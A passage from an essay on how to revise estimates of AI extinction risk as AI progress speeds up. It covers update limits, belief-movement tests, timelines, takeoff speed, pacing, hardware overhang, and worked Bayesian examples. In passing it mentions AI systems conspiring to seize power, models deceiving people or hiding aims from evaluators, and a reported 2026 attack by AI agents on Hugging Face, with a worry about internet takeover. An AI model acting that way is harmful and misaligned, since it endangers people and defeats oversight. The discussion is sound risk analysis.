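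The limit does not work the same way for falls. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that a forecaster at 10% can, without inconsistency, expect a 60% chance of halving their estimate to 5% and a 40% chance of raising it to 17.5%, since these average 10%. We can limit falls by applying the rule to the probability of survival instead. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom gives survival 0.01%, so they should see at most a 1% chance of ever giving it 1%. A person very close to 0% or 100% should therefore expect little change, while a forecaster at 5% or 10% can easily expect to become much less worried.

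### How far expected progress can raise the estimate

A similar argument limits the effect of progress that has already happened. Let q be the probability that the forecaster gave in advance to progress at least this fast. The futures in which progress is this fast and extinction follows are only some of the futures that end in extinction, so:

q × P(extinction | progress this fast) ≤ P(extinction)

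Dividing both sides by q shows that the new estimate can be at most 1/q times the old one. The estimate can therefore double at most once for each bit of surprisal.

| Probability given in advance to progress this fast | Surprisal | Largest possible multiple | Highest new estimate, starting from 1% | Highest new estimate, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.3 bits | 1.25 | 1.25% | 6.25% |
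| 50% | 1 bit | 2 | 2% | 10% |
| 22% | 2.2 bits | 4.5 | 4.5% | 23% |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 2.3% | 5.4 bits | 43 | 43% | no limit |

The last row uses the probability that the tournament's superforecasters gave to an AI system winning Olympiad gold by 2025. A forecaster who started at 5% has no limit in that row because 43 times 5% is more than 100%.

These are ceilings, and the estimate may well rise by less or not rise at all. To update the estimate, multiply it by the probability of such fast progress in the futures that end in extinction, divided by its probability in all futures. The estimate reaches the ceiling only if every future that ends in extinction contains progress this fast. In the example of 1,000 futures, fast progress had a probability of 22%, so the estimate could have risen 4.5-fold to 23%. But only 60% of the extinction futures had fast progress, so it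 rose 2.7-fold to 13.6%.

The Olympiad result shows that the actual change can be far below the ceiling. A forecaster who gave the gold medal a 2.3% chance and extinction a 1% chance could in theory raise the extinction estimate to 43%, but only by believing that AI always wins the medal by 2025 in the futures where it later destroys humanity, which is hard to defend. The estimate rises to 2% if they think the medal was twice as likely in those futures as in general, and stays at 1% if they think it was equally likely, however much the result surprised them.

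In the waterfall case, the estimate does reach the ceiling. You had an 80% chance of passing no sign, so passing none can multiply the estimate by at most 1.25, from 8% to 10%. It rises by the full amount because nobody can die at a waterfall that doesn't exist. To jump to 50%, you would need further evidence that the waterfall was unusually big.

We can also use the limit to check an estimate before the news arrives. Today's estimate must be at least q times the estimate the forecaster would hold after seeing the evidence. Carlsmith imagines a skeptic who puts the risk below 0.1% until a respectable journal such as *Nature* publishes a paper that treats the argument seriously. If the skeptic sees a 10% chance of such a paper within a few years and would then go above 1%, the estimate should already be above 0.1%. Similarly, people who say they will start to worry when the experts do should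 already worry in proportion to how likely that is.

The ceiling applies only to the part of a rise that comes from the speed of progress. Suppose a forecaster gave this speed a 50% chance, and their estimate has since risen from 1% to 10%. The speed can explain at most a doubling, to 2%, so at least a fivefold rise must come from something else. This could be other evidence, such as experts' warnings or the failure of a safety technique, but the forecaster should then have given that evidence at most a 20% chance, assuming progress this fast. Carlsmith notes that such evidence can build up without the person keeping track of it. If no such evidence explains the rest of the rise, the old estimate did not match the forecaster's other beliefs.

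### What Carlsmith's 5% implied

Carlsmith found a mismatch of this kind in his own report. He had put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the probability of the relevant AI systems arriving by then at 65%. The catastrophe could not happen without those systems, so his probability of catastrophe if they did arrive was 5% divided by 65%, or about 8%.

This meant that if the systems arrived, he should expect to face machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion and still be about 92% confident that humanity would be fine. When he thought about it, he expected instead to be "very scared", so he decided that the 5% was too low. The essay suggests that the main problem was how dangerous he thought such systems would be, rather than how soon he expected them. If he kept the 65% when he later raised his overall estimate above 10%, his estimate of the risk if the systems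 arrived must have risen above 15%.

He had given the systems a 65% chance of arriving, so learning that they had arrived could multiply his estimate by at most 1.54. That would raise it from 5% to 7.7%, so their arrival alone could not have brought it to 10%.

Carlsmith's check depends on trusting the fear he expects to feel. He considers the objection that people worried about AI may be too fearful, and compares them with someone who has a phobia of flying. Such a person knows their estimate of the chance of a crash will rise once they board the plane, but they shouldn't raise it now. He trusts his future self more on AI because he will have seen much more evidence by then. He also accepts that he must listen if his future self is less afraid.

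According to a principle philosophers call Reflection, people should defer to the beliefs they expect to hold later. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, treats the future self as an advisor and amends the principle for cases in which that advisor has lost information. Forecasters should therefore average only the later estimates that they would regard as sound responses to evidence. They have reason to revise if they expect to learn something frightening, but not if they merely expect to panic.

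### A budget for changes of mind

The limits so far apply to single rises in the estimate. Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019) derives a test for a whole series of revisions. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in the estimate, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the estimate. Uncertainty is therefore greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement must equal the expected reduction in uncertainty.

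The proof takes two lines. Let p be today's estimate and p′ the next one, whose average is p. Then:

average of (p′ − p)² = average of p′² − p²

p(1 − p) − average of p′(1 − p′) = average of p′² − p²

The right-hand sides are the same, so expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty at every step. If the forecaster eventually learns the answer, uncertainty ends at zero, and the expected movement over the whole series is p(1 − p). For a starting estimate of 10%, that is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A ten-point swing adds 0.1² = 0.01 to movement, so nine such swings would equal the expected total.

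This is an average, so a rational forecaster can exceed it. For a starting estimate of 10%, Augenblick and Rabin prove only that a rational forecaster's total movement has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 1.64, which is about 164 ten-point swings. Their best estimates for other cases suggest that the true threshold is lower, but one person's record will still rarely prove much about whether they are updating rationally.

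Much of the budget for an extinction forecast may go to a change that nobody lives to record. Suppose a forecaster stays at 10% and gets no clues until the outcome is settled. In the 10% of futures that end in extinction, the final change is 90 points and uses 0.81. In the rest, it is 10 points and uses 0.01. The average is 0.09, as it should be, but 0.081 of it comes from the futures in which everyone dies. A living forecaster who has already made nine ten-point swings may therefore have moved much more than forecasters usually should in futures where people survive.

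The test is more powerful when it pools many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 people who made nearly 600,000 forecasts about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their estimates moved about 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. Random reporting error could explain this only if it was implausibly large, about 13 percentage points for estimates near 50%. Forecasters who moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second half, so overreaction seems to be a lasting trait. Organizers paid them for taking part, not for accuracy, and the questions had little to do with AI. Still, the result suggests that someone whose estimate has swung sharply with each new model has reason to suspect overreaction.

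People have also used the budget to argue that good forecasters should revise often. Thomas Kwa, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, considers an estimate that starts at 50% and always moves up or down by one point until it reaches 0% or 100%. The estimate takes 2,500 steps on average to get there, or four to five a week if the question is settled at an even pace over ten years. Starting from 10%, it would take an average of 900. One reader, whose estimate had been moving by five points every one to three weeks, calculated that ten years allowed only about 100 such steps and concluded that he was changing his estimate too much.

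The result depends heavily on the evidence coming in small, regular pieces. A commenter, Lawrence, gives the opposite case, in which disaster has a 50% chance of striking without warning at some random time in the next ten years. The estimate would then change by about a tenth of a point in a typical week. Kwa and Lawrence agree that people should not try to make one-point revisions every week. They would do better to think about the question itself, since the budget describes what a good forecaster's record should look like on average and doesn't help them interpret today's news.

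### Slow updating and "just update all the way"

Some people's estimates of AI risk creep upward for years and hardly ever fall. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* argues that it can be a mistake for them to jump straight to where the trend is heading, as critics commonly say they should.

Suppose AI will destroy humanity unless someone solves alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the aims its developers intend, within ten years. Suppose also that each year brings a 10% chance of a solution. (The numbers are invented.) The risk today is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. After a year without a solution it rises to 39%, after five years to 59% and after nine to 90%. The forecaster knows in advance that the estimate will rise this way if no one finds a solution. Raising it to 90% now would still be wrong, because there is a 65% chance that someone will find a solution within the ten years, and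 the estimate would then drop to zero.

Augenblick and Rabin discuss a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without one slightly raises his chance of winning. If he wins, an observer's estimate will have risen in many tiny steps and never fallen, though the observer did nothing wrong. They prove that, for this reason, no test can show from a single series of estimates that a forecaster revised too little.

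In other cases the complaint is justified. The same post gives the example of someone who thinks a specific obstacle stands in the way of dangerous AI. If that obstacle disappears, the person should make the whole revision at once. For instance, someone who believed AI was safe only because it couldn't carry out long tasks would have no reason to spread the revision over several years after seeing it complete one.

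A steady rise can also mean that the person has already raised the estimate too much. A commenter on the post imagines someone who hears one acquaintance after another say they now believe a claim. Each announcement is some evidence, but the acquaintances may all be relying on the same technical argument. If the listener treats the announcements as independent, the estimate will end up too high. Extrapolating the trend would then make the error worse, and the listener should instead undo some of the earlier revisions. This seems a real danger with AI risk, because people who follow the subject tend to read the same reports and then each other's reactions to them.

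To tell these cases apart, we can ask the forecaster what they might have seen that would have lowered their estimate, and how likely they thought it was. In the alignment example, a solution would have lowered it, and the forecaster gave that a 10% chance each year. A forecaster who can't name anything, and who expected all along to become more worried, should have started with a higher estimate.

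The 1/x limit also applies to a slow rise. In the alignment example, the estimate rises 2.6-fold, from 35% to 90%, so the rise should have had at most a 39% chance of happening. That is exactly the chance of nine years passing without a solution. A forecaster whose estimate has drifted from 2% to 20% should have thought at the start that it had at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 20%, however small each step was.

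### Whether the rule applies to real people

The most basic objection is that people don't have the beliefs that these calculations require. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubts that anyone has well-defined probabilities for everything they might believe in every possible future. The commenter adds that people can refuse losing bets, and that the arguments they have now are what matter, since their future selves can't send anything back.

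Carlsmith accepts much of this. He imagines someone who has to give the probability that the next president will be a potato. The person says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰, and the questioner points out that such a large change should have been almost impossible. The person had made up both numbers. Carlsmith also says that his own worry varies from day to day. On some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the story of AI systems conspiring to seize power seems too specific to believe. Grace suggested to him that people may be able to hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, so they focus on different considerations at different times.

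Others reject the rule even as an ideal. According to *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, the MIT professor Kevin Dorst argues that it can be rational to predict which way one's beliefs will change, in a way that violates conservation of expected evidence. He uses this to explain political polarization. The post defends the standard view.

This objection is a good reason not to treat the limits as precise descriptions of what anyone believes, especially for tiny probabilities. But the rule can still be useful to a forecaster who doesn't have a full set of beliefs about the future. Two of the numbers in Carlsmith's report, 5% and 65%, alone implied a conditional risk of about 8%, which he found he didn't believe. The calculation showed that his numbers conflicted with his expectations, but couldn't show which were wrong. By the same rule, he should have thought in 2021 that his estimate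 had a less than even chance of more than doubling, as it soon did. He isn't sure that new evidence justified the change, and thinks he may have been wrong to start with.

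## How faster progress could raise or lower the risk

Faster progress brings dangerous AI closer, and it may make that AI more or less likely to kill everyone once it exists. How much the earlier arrival changes an extinction estimate depends on the date the estimate runs to.

### Dated and eventual estimates

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI powerful enough to cause extinction will arrive by 2035, and a 10% chance that such AI would cause extinction soon after arriving. Their estimate of extinction risk from AI arriving by 2035 is 30% of 10%, or 3%. Then progress is faster than they forecast, and they raise the chance of arrival by 2035 to 60%. Their risk estimate doubles to 6%, although they think the AI itself is no more dangerous than before.

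The estimate of eventual risk hardly changes, because the forecaster already expected such AI to arrive at some point. The table adds invented probabilities for later deadlines and keeps the conditional risk at 10% throughout.

| Deadline | Chance of arrival, before and after the surprise | Risk estimate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 30% → 60% | 3% → 6% |
| 2050 | 60% → 80% | 6% → 8% |
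| 2100 | 85% → 92% | 8.5% → 9.2% |
| None | 95% → 97% | 9.5% → 9.7% |

This forecaster could truthfully say that their estimate has doubled or that it has barely changed. The calculation assumes that extinction follows arrival quickly. If extinction usually came five years after arrival, the estimate for 2035 would depend on the chance of arrival by 2030, which may have risen by a larger factor.

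The estimate of eventual extinction risk moves more if the conditional risk depends on when the AI arrives. Suppose the AI is certain to arrive eventually, and the forecaster puts the risk at 12% if it arrives by 2035 and 8% if it arrives later. Raising the chance of early arrival from 30% to 60% then raises the eventual risk from 9.2% to 10.4%. If the forecaster instead thinks early arrival is safer, with a risk of 8% for early and 12% for late, the same change lowers the eventual risk from 10.8% to 9.6%. The risk of extinction by 2035 doubles in both cases. In the second case, the forecaster can consistently say that extinction by 2035 has become twice as likely and that humanity's long-run prospects have improved.

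### Early arrival and a rapid final climb

Fast progress can mean that AI reaches human level early, or that it then advances quickly from human level to far beyond it. AI researchers usually call the first short timelines and the second fast takeoff, and a person can forecast either without forecasting the other.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, though he expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition began slowly. The forum discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI considered "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" the safest combination. On this view, the early arrival of AI could be good news, as long as progress afterward is gradual.

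AI progress would be fastest if AI could keep speeding up its own development. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks this has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build its next generation. In the same month, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the process was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

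Their calculation follows a loop in which more research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI adds to research effort. They estimate from past growth rates that doubling research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. For the acceleration to sustain itself without more people or chips, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort again, which requires each point to make research about 15% more productive.

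Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. Assuming AI added nothing to their productivity at the start of that period, that is a gain of about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make them roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they think the gain per point is rising. They describe the calibration as very rough and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

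Amodei could still be right that AI research has sped up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models improvements as compounding when the feedback is stronger than the rate at which further progress gets harder. In this model, progress can be rapid without compounding, and compounding can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. A forecaster therefore can't infer from a run of surprising test results how the final stage of progress will go.

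A self-sustaining acceleration could also stop early. Suppose training a model requires two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step became free, the total cost would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They also think progress is more likely to accelerate first on tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than on all tasks at once. An acceleration limited to those tasks could still be dangerous, since breaking into computer systems is mostly programming, but it might not produce AI that can do everything needed to cause extinction.

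How early arrival changes the risk estimate depends on how the forecaster thinks it is linked to the speed of the climb. Suppose they put the risk at 16% after a rapid climb and 4% after a gradual one, whatever the date, and gave early arrival a 30% chance. These figures are invented. The table shows their risk estimate before and after they learn that AI will arrive early.

| Chance of a rapid climb if AI arrives early | Chance of a rapid climb if it arrives late | Estimate before | Estimate after |
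|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 60% | 40% | 9.5% | 11.2% |
| 30% | 50% | 9.3% | 7.6% |

The second row applies to someone who thinks AI is arriving early because it is already speeding up research. The third applies to someone who agrees with Altman. A forecaster who has never considered how the speed of progress affects the risk has no basis for choosing a row, however much the progress surprised them.

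Policies can also delay later milestones more than earlier ones. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports modeling by the AI Futures Project in which this wait delays the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, which lengthens the gap between them by 1.5 to 3 months. The estimates are very uncertain and rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

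### Less time to prepare

The most common argument that speed is dangerous is that safety research and institutions need time. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk" if developers used it to work on alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for more careful operations, better alignment, more testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that a sudden increase in capabilities would leave less time for technical and social safeguards, and that regulators and courts would fall behind.

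Some years are more useful to safety research than others. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares using them to learn about alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. If he is right, AI that arrived three years early by skipping years like 2023 would set safety research back only a little, and much less than AI that went from today's level to a critical one in six months.

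The value of extra time also depends on how hard alignment is. In the earlier example, where AI destroys humanity unless someone solves alignment first, that difficulty affects how much safer a world with ten years left is than one with five.

| Chance of a solution each year | Risk with ten years left | Risk with five years left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 10% | 35% | 59% | 24 points |
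| 50% | 0.1% | 3% | 3 points |

Faster progress adds the most percentage points to the risk when alignment is moderately hard. If alignment is very hard, humanity probably fails even with slower progress, and if it is easy, humanity probably succeeds even with faster progress. Faster progress therefore gives someone who is very pessimistic or very optimistic about alignment little reason to change their estimate by many percentage points.

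Amodei's disagreement with his critics is partly about short delays. Lifland and Häggström both think more time would help, but they expect less from a short delay than he does. Lifland doubts that we are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and thinks that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 isn't enough and the driver has to stop.

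Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, suggest that with the right preparation we might be able to manage the risks of automated AI research even while AI progresses faster than it does today. If so, the extinction risk given fast progress depends on what people do before it arrives. Governments are the weak point in this preparation because they act slowly. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Tolkien's Treebeard, a sentient tree who takes a full day to say hello.

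### Competition

Fast progress can make competition more dangerous, because falling a few months behind is a bigger disadvantage when everyone is moving quickly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that during an acceleration, a small lead in technical skill could turn into a large gap in power between companies or countries. A company that expects this has a stronger reason to cut a round of safety tests short.

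Early arrival could instead make competition easier to control. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 post by two people outside OpenAI, sets out the fullest version of Altman's case, though neither writer fully accepted it. They noted that only a handful of companies could then build the most advanced AI, that all were Western, and that most took the risk seriously. Waiting might bring in more companies, including less cautious and Chinese ones, so it might be better for the dangerous period to come while few people had to agree.

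This argument looks weaker now than it did in 2023. Lifland thinks a slowdown long enough to make the risk very small would probably need an international agreement, because America's lead over China is far shorter than the delay required. A commenter on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* had already objected that ChatGPT greatly intensified the race. Early arrival helps only if companies coordinate, and OpenAI's own product had made that harder.

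Amodei (2026) replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also spread good practices. He says that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, those companies become more interested in it. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Amodei runs Anthropic, which benefits if people believe his account.

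Fast progress can be evidence of intense competition even if it doesn't cause that competition. Companies that fear their rivals spend more and release sooner, so rivalry may produce both speed and carelessness. Slowing one company down would not remove the rivalry. But a forecaster estimating the risk given fast progress should include the effects of rivalry, because that estimate covers everything that tends to accompany speed. The debate about pacing is mostly about what speed causes, so its conclusions don't directly apply to a risk estimate.

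### Unused computing power

The main argument that faster AI progress now could reduce risk later is that it leaves less time for computer chips to accumulate before powerful AI arrives. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone works out how to build the first one, so a great many could be running as soon as the first is built. If AI arrived earlier, while chips were scarce, there would be fewer copies at first and a slower increase after that.

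AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* applies this to a pause. If governments banned all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lifted the ban, companies could immediately train much larger models than before, because chips would have kept improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, companies would have about 11 times as much computing capacity after a two-year pause. Researchers would then have less time to study each generation of models before the next one appeared.

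The overhang argument assumes that chip production would keep growing at its usual rate during a pause. In the discussion of *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, one side thinks production depends heavily on demand from the leading AI companies, so a pause would slow it. The other side answers that Nvidia built its business on video games and that people would keep using existing models.

The overhang argument also assumes that AI would catch up afterward to where it would have been without the pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* raises the alternative that progress would resume at its old rate. AI Impacts looked for similar cases in other technologies and found no clear example, though *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* mentions a partial one in land speed records, where the gains did not last. Many technologies depend on one very important input, as vehicles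 do on engines and AI does on chips, so the lack of clear examples is some evidence against a catch-up in AI, but it doesn't rule one out.

Even if the catch-up is real, it may make a pause less useful without making it harmful. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes these two claims, which people often confuse when arguing about pauses. A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* guesses that a pause might gain six months at today's level of AI and lose three months at a more advanced level. The pause would then do net harm only if a month at the advanced level was worth more than two months now. Another commenter thinks that time during the climb is ten times as valuable for alignment research, in which case the pause would do net harm. Both commenters' numbers are guesses, but anyone who argues that a pause does net harm has to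 estimate how much time it gains and loses, and how much that time is worth at each level.

Whether fast progress uses up spare computing power depends on what caused it. If companies progressed faster than expected because they bought and used more chips, they have less room to expand suddenly later. If the cause was better algorithms, existing chips can now do more than expected, which adds to the spare capacity. One reader of Altman's essay similarly objected that if AI reaches human level very early, companies will still be spending far less on computing than they could, leaving plenty of room for AI to improve rapidly. Another asked why Altman was raising money to manufacture more chips if he was worried about unused ones.

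A forecaster who lowers the conditional risk for this reason should first check that spending caused the faster progress. The argument also depends on extra spending now slowing progress later, which may not happen if AI itself is finding the better algorithms.

### Warnings and political attention

Early systems may fail in ways that alert people to the danger before later systems can kill them. As part of its plan in 2023, OpenAI wanted to release less powerful systems first and learn from them, so that humanity would have more than one chance to get things right.

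A warning reduces the risk only if weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones, people respond, and they have time to do so. Faster progress mainly shortens that time. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Amodei worried that a more capable group with similar aims could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Companies can change their procedures in that time, but few legislatures can pass and enforce a law.

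Companies may never respond to early warnings about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI to an oil company that promises to behave well once climate change becomes a crisis. Such a company has a reason to keep waiting for a final proof that never arrives. Forecasters who expect early warnings to make faster progress safer should therefore name an event that they think would change what companies do.

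A forecaster who was about to join the UK's AI Safety Institute wrote that their probability of doom had fallen from about 30% to about 25% after GPT-4, mainly because governments had begun to take AI seriously. That lowers the odds from 3:7 to 1:3, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.78.

GPT-4's abilities had hardly surprised this forecaster, apart from its handling of images, and their timelines had not changed. They lowered their estimate because the government response surprised them. Someone who had already expected that response should not have lowered theirs, even if GPT-4 itself astonished them. If the government attention later produced no results, the forecaster would have reason to move back toward 30%.

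Public opposition can also slow AI directly. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Most people who object to a data center near their home probably aren't thinking about extinction. Their opposition may delay dangerous AI, which lowers the estimated risk of extinction by a given date, without making that AI any safer when it arrives.

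### AI help with safety research

The time argument assumes that a year of safety research always achieves about the same amount, but better AI could make each year more productive. OpenAI planned to use AI first to help people evaluate other models' work, and later to come up with new alignment ideas. Altman added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase.

The ratio of safety research to capability research matters more than the number of years. If AI triples the speed of both, capability gains that would have taken three years take one, but the same amount of safety research gets done along the way, so the conditional risk need not rise. If AI triples the speed of capability research but only doubles that of safety research, a third less safety research gets done by the time AI reaches each capability level. Laws and public debate don't speed up in the same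 way, so they would fall behind in both cases.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* describes the optimistic version, in which each generation of AI helps align the next. For this to work, building an AI that can help with alignment must be much easier than solving alignment, checking alignment research must be easier than doing it, and fairly narrow AI must be good enough for the job. Each generation must also be only a little more capable than the last, because after a large jump the older model may be unable to judge the newer one.

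A commenter on the post doubts that people will be able to evaluate AI once it is smarter than they are. Lifland describes the companies' plans for using AI in this way as "nebulous". There is also some reason to expect AI to help mostly with capability research, because it improves fastest at tasks with results that are easy to check, and it is easier to check that a program runs faster than that a model has no hidden aims. METR's finding that models couldn't design useful new tests of AI also supports this expectation. Of the four arguments that speed lowers the risk, this one could have the largest effect if it is true, but there is little evidence for it so far.

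The kind of AI that arrives early also matters. Some years ago, human-level AI seemed most likely to come from agents that learned by playing games and knew little about human values. Language models already know a lot about what people want, so they may be easier to align. One forum commenter shortened their timelines because of language models but lowered their probability of doom for this reason. The lower risk came from the design of the AI, so a forecaster shouldn't attribute it to faster progress.

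### Writing down a conditional risk for each scenario

These arguments don't support a general answer, and I would find it hard to defend a single number based on the evidence. Rapid progress in the final stage looks dangerous on almost every argument, while early arrival by itself could raise or lower the risk.

A forecaster should therefore write down a conditional risk for each speed scenario and give a reason wherever two of them differ. "Fast progress" is too vague to be one of the scenarios, since it should say whether AI arrives early, climbs quickly at the end, or both. An invented example might look like this:

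| Speed scenario | Conditional risk | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Late arrival, gradual climb | 4% | Starting point for the comparison |
| Early arrival, gradual climb | 5% | Fewer years of safety research, partly offset by earlier political attention |
| Late arrival, rapid climb | 14% | Little time to respond to warnings, and many unused chips |
| Early arrival, rapid climb | 16% | Little time to respond to warnings, and less safety research before the climb begins |

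A forecaster comparing reasons to raise or lower the estimate should count each one only once. Faster progress leaves less time for research, for passing laws and for responding to warnings, but these reasons overlap, so a forecaster who adds several percentage points for each may count the same danger three times.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about specific progress scenarios partly to find out how much risk rapid progress adds. The median answers of 2% and 10% show how much the risk differs but not why. A forecaster who records a reason for each number can check it later. For example, if the 5% in the second row depends on early political attention and governments lose interest, it should go up. A forecaster who can't think of any reason for two scenarios to differ should give them the same conditional risk, in which case learning which of them is true won't change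 the estimate.

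## Calculating the revised estimate

Once a forecaster has written down a conditional risk for each speed scenario, they can calculate the revised estimate in a few lines of arithmetic. The calculation also uses the probability they gave each scenario before the news and the probability of the observed progress if that scenario is true.

The numbers in this example are invented. Two forecasters, Nadia and Tom, agree that the risk of AI causing extinction by 2100 is 2% if progress is slow, 6% if it is medium and 20% if it is fast. They disagree only about how likely each scenario is. Nadia expected fast progress and Tom did not.

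| Speed scenario | Conditional risk | Nadia's probability | Tom's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2% | 20% | 60% |
| Medium | 6% | 30% | 30% |
| Fast | 20% | 50% | 10% |

Their risk estimates are the averages of the conditional risks, weighted by these probabilities:

Nadia: 0.2 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.2%

Tom: 0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.0%

A few years later, they check the indicators they chose in advance and find that AI has improved quickly. They agree that progress at least this fast had a 5% chance of occurring in the slow scenario, 25% in the medium one and 70% in the fast one. These figures don't have to add up to 100%, though here they do, because each is a probability within a different scenario. Only their ratios affect the result, so halving all three would not change Nadia's or Tom's revised estimate.

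### Updating on speed

Tom multiplies his earlier probability for each scenario by the chance of seeing this progress in that scenario. The three products add up to 17.5%, the probability his old forecast gave to progress this fast. He divides each product by 17.5% to get the scenario's new probability, then averages the conditional risks again, using the new probabilities as weights.

| Tom | Earlier probability | Chance of this progress | Product | New probability | Conditional risk | Contribution to estimate |
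|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60% | 5% | 3.0% | 17.1% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Medium | 30% | 25% | 7.5% | 42.9% | 6% | 2.6% |
| Fast | 10% | 70% | 7.0% | 40.0% | 20% | 8.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 17.5% | 100% | | 10.9% |

Nadia does the same with her own probabilities.

| Nadia | Earlier probability | Chance of this progress | Product | New probability | Conditional risk | Contribution to estimate |
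|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20% | 5% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 2% | 0.05% |
| Medium | 30% | 25% | 7.5% | 17.2% | 6% | 1.0% |
| Fast | 50% | 70% | 35.0% | 80.5% | 20% | 16.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 43.5% | 100% | | 17.2% |

Tom's estimate rises from 5.0% to 10.9%, a factor of 2.2, and Nadia's rises from 12.2% to 17.2%, a factor of 1.4. The progress was more surprising to Tom (2.5 bits) than to Nadia (1.2 bits), so his estimate rises by a larger factor, but it remains lower than hers. He has no reason to match her estimate, because he still thinks there is a 60% chance that the world is in the slow or medium scenario.

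After the news, Tom still thinks the medium scenario is slightly more probable than the fast one. He had thought it three times as likely, and progress this fast had a 25% chance of appearing in it. Raising his estimate all the way to 20% would be a mistake, because it would treat the fast scenario as certain.

Evidence about speed alone can't push either estimate above 20%, because each is a weighted average of 2%, 6% and 20%. If Tom and Nadia see two more rounds of equally strong evidence, each independent of the others within any one scenario, Tom's estimate rises from 10.9% to 15.8% and then 18.3%, while Nadia's rises from 17.2% to 19.0% and then 19.6%. Their disagreement about speed shrinks as the evidence accumulates, and both estimates approach the 20% they agreed on at the start.

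If progress this fast had not appeared, Tom should have lowered his estimate. The chances of not seeing it were 95%, 75% and 30% in the three scenarios, so the same steps give:

(0.6 × 0.95 × 2% + 0.3 × 0.75 × 6% + 0.1 × 0.30 × 20%) / 0.825 = 3.7%

He had an 82.5% chance of falling to 3.7% and a 17.5% chance of rising to 10.9%, and these average 5.0%, as they must.

We can also express the revisions as likelihood ratios. On Tom's numbers, progress this fast appears in 38% of the futures that end in extinction and 16% of those that don't, a ratio of 2.3. On Nadia's, the figures are 61% and 41%, a ratio of 1.5. The ratios differ even though Tom and Nadia agree about the risk in each scenario and how well the evidence fits it. Nadia expects fast progress in many of the futures where humanity survives, so for her it is weaker evidence of extinction. Forecasters therefore can't just adopt someone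 else's likelihood ratio for fast progress, even if they share that person's views about danger.

### Other conditional risks and noisier evidence

Tom's estimate rises because he thinks fast progress is more dangerous. The next table repeats the calculation with the same scenario probabilities and evidence but different conditional risks.

| Conditional risk if progress is slow, medium, fast | Nadia's estimate | Tom's estimate |
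|---|---|---|
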